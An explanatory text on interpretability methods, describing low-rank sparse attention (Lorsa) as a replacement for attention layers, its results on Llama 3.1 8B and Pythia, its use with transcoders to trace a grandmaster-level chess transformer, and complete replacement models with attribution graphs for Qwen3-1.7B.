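Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces a whole attention layer, including the choice of where to attend. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train it to reproduce the layer's output from the layer's input, by minimising the squared error. It has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

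$$z^h_q = \sum_{k \le q} w^h_{qk} \left(v^h \cdot x_k\right), \qquad \hat{y}_q = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^h_q\, o^h .$$

Head $h$ takes the dot product of its input vector $v^h$ with each token's vector and averages the results, using its own attention weights. This gives the activation $z^h_q$, which scales the head's output vector $o^h$. Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute at each token. If a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the dot products are 2 and 0.4, its activation is $1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6$. The two terms show how much each token contributed to the activation.

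| | Per-layer transcoder | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|
| Stands in for | one MLP | one attention layer |
| Each unit reads | one token | the current token and earlier ones |
| What makes a unit active | its score on that token | its attention weights and its readings |
| Each unit writes | a multiple of one vector | a multiple of one vector |
| Weights shared between units | none | query and key weights, within groups |

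For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 attention heads, He and colleagues trained about 32,000 Lorsa heads, with 128 active per token. This took eight times as many weights as the original layer. They had to share query and key weights across groups of 128 heads, because shrinking the QK circuit clearly hurt performance. Heads in a group therefore attend to the same tokens and differ only in the information they move from those tokens.

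About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to functions that the original layer spreads over several heads. One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, which continues repeated phrases with "you", was split almost equally between two original heads. Automated ratings found Lorsa heads about as interpretable as the features of SAEs trained on attention outputs. Lorsa did better in six comparisons, the SAEs did better in three, and there was no significant difference in 15.

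Some Lorsa heads in the Llama model divide up simple arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three heads carry the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

A Lorsa head's attention still needs an explanation, since its QK circuit has as many dimensions as an ordinary head's. He et al. also looked for Lorsa heads that depend on each other across layers, as the two heads of an induction circuit do, but found none in their early attempts. Replacing each attention layer doesn't by itself recover the link missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph.

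Like a transcoder, Lorsa has the weakness that it only has to match the outputs of the layer it replaces. If two tokens hold the same information, a Lorsa head can read it from one while the original head reads it from the other, without increasing the loss.

### A chess network with both parts replaced

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues used Lorsa and transcoders together to study a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The model's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. The researchers gave every MLP a transcoder and every attention layer a Lorsa, each with 16,384 features, 30 of them active on each square.

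For all the surrogates, the average error was less than 0.3 times the length of the average output vector, and the explained variance was above 0.6. The Lorsas explained less of the variance in the middle layers. The error ratio makes the surrogates look better than explained variance does, because it includes the average output, which a constant can reproduce without any features. Explained variance leaves the average out, and by that measure the surrogates could be missing up to 40% of the variation. Both measures score each surrogate separately, so they don't show how well the network would play with all of them in place.

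To connect the features, Lin and colleagues removed one feature's contribution from the original network's stream, let the remaining layers run without freezing attention, and recorded how later features and move probabilities changed. These measurements include effects on where heads attend, but each edge gets only one number, which doesn't separate those effects from changes in what the heads carry.

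In their main example, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 also controls that square. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7:

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Block attention from d3 to h7 in the three features | 23.35% |
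| Subtract twice each feature's contribution | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as defended by the enemy rook | 9.32% |

The modest drop in the second row suggests that much of the information about the bishop reaches h7 in other ways. The collapse in the third row is less informative, because subtracting twice a feature's contribution does more than remove it. Lin and colleagues interpret the three features as an example of cross-layer superposition because removing any one of them had only a weak effect. The effect could also be weak if later layers repeat what an earlier one has already done.

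The last row is a better test of a label. A Lorsa feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, the mating move became much less likely, as it should if the rook could recapture the queen.

Three chess players also rated how consistently the features were active, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for MLP neurons. The players didn't see which squares a Lorsa feature was reading from, so its rating may understate how interpretable these features are in use.

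### Complete replacement models for language

The research group OpenMOSS brought the same combination to language models in February 2026 under the name complete replacement models, according to its *Llamascopium* page. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include both Lorsa features and transcoder features as nodes. For each Lorsa feature, a panel lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both in pairs and individually.

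Listing one total per feature keeps the list short. If each token has 100 active features, there are 200 totals instead of 10,000 pairs. But contributions can cancel within a total. If a query feature adds 2 to the score together with one key feature and subtracts 2 together with another, its total is zero, even though it may determine which token the head attends to.

Replacing attention as well as the MLPs adds a second source of error to every layer. Kamath and colleagues tried surrogates for attention and SAEs of attention outputs before settling on SAEs of the residual stream. With the first two methods, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.
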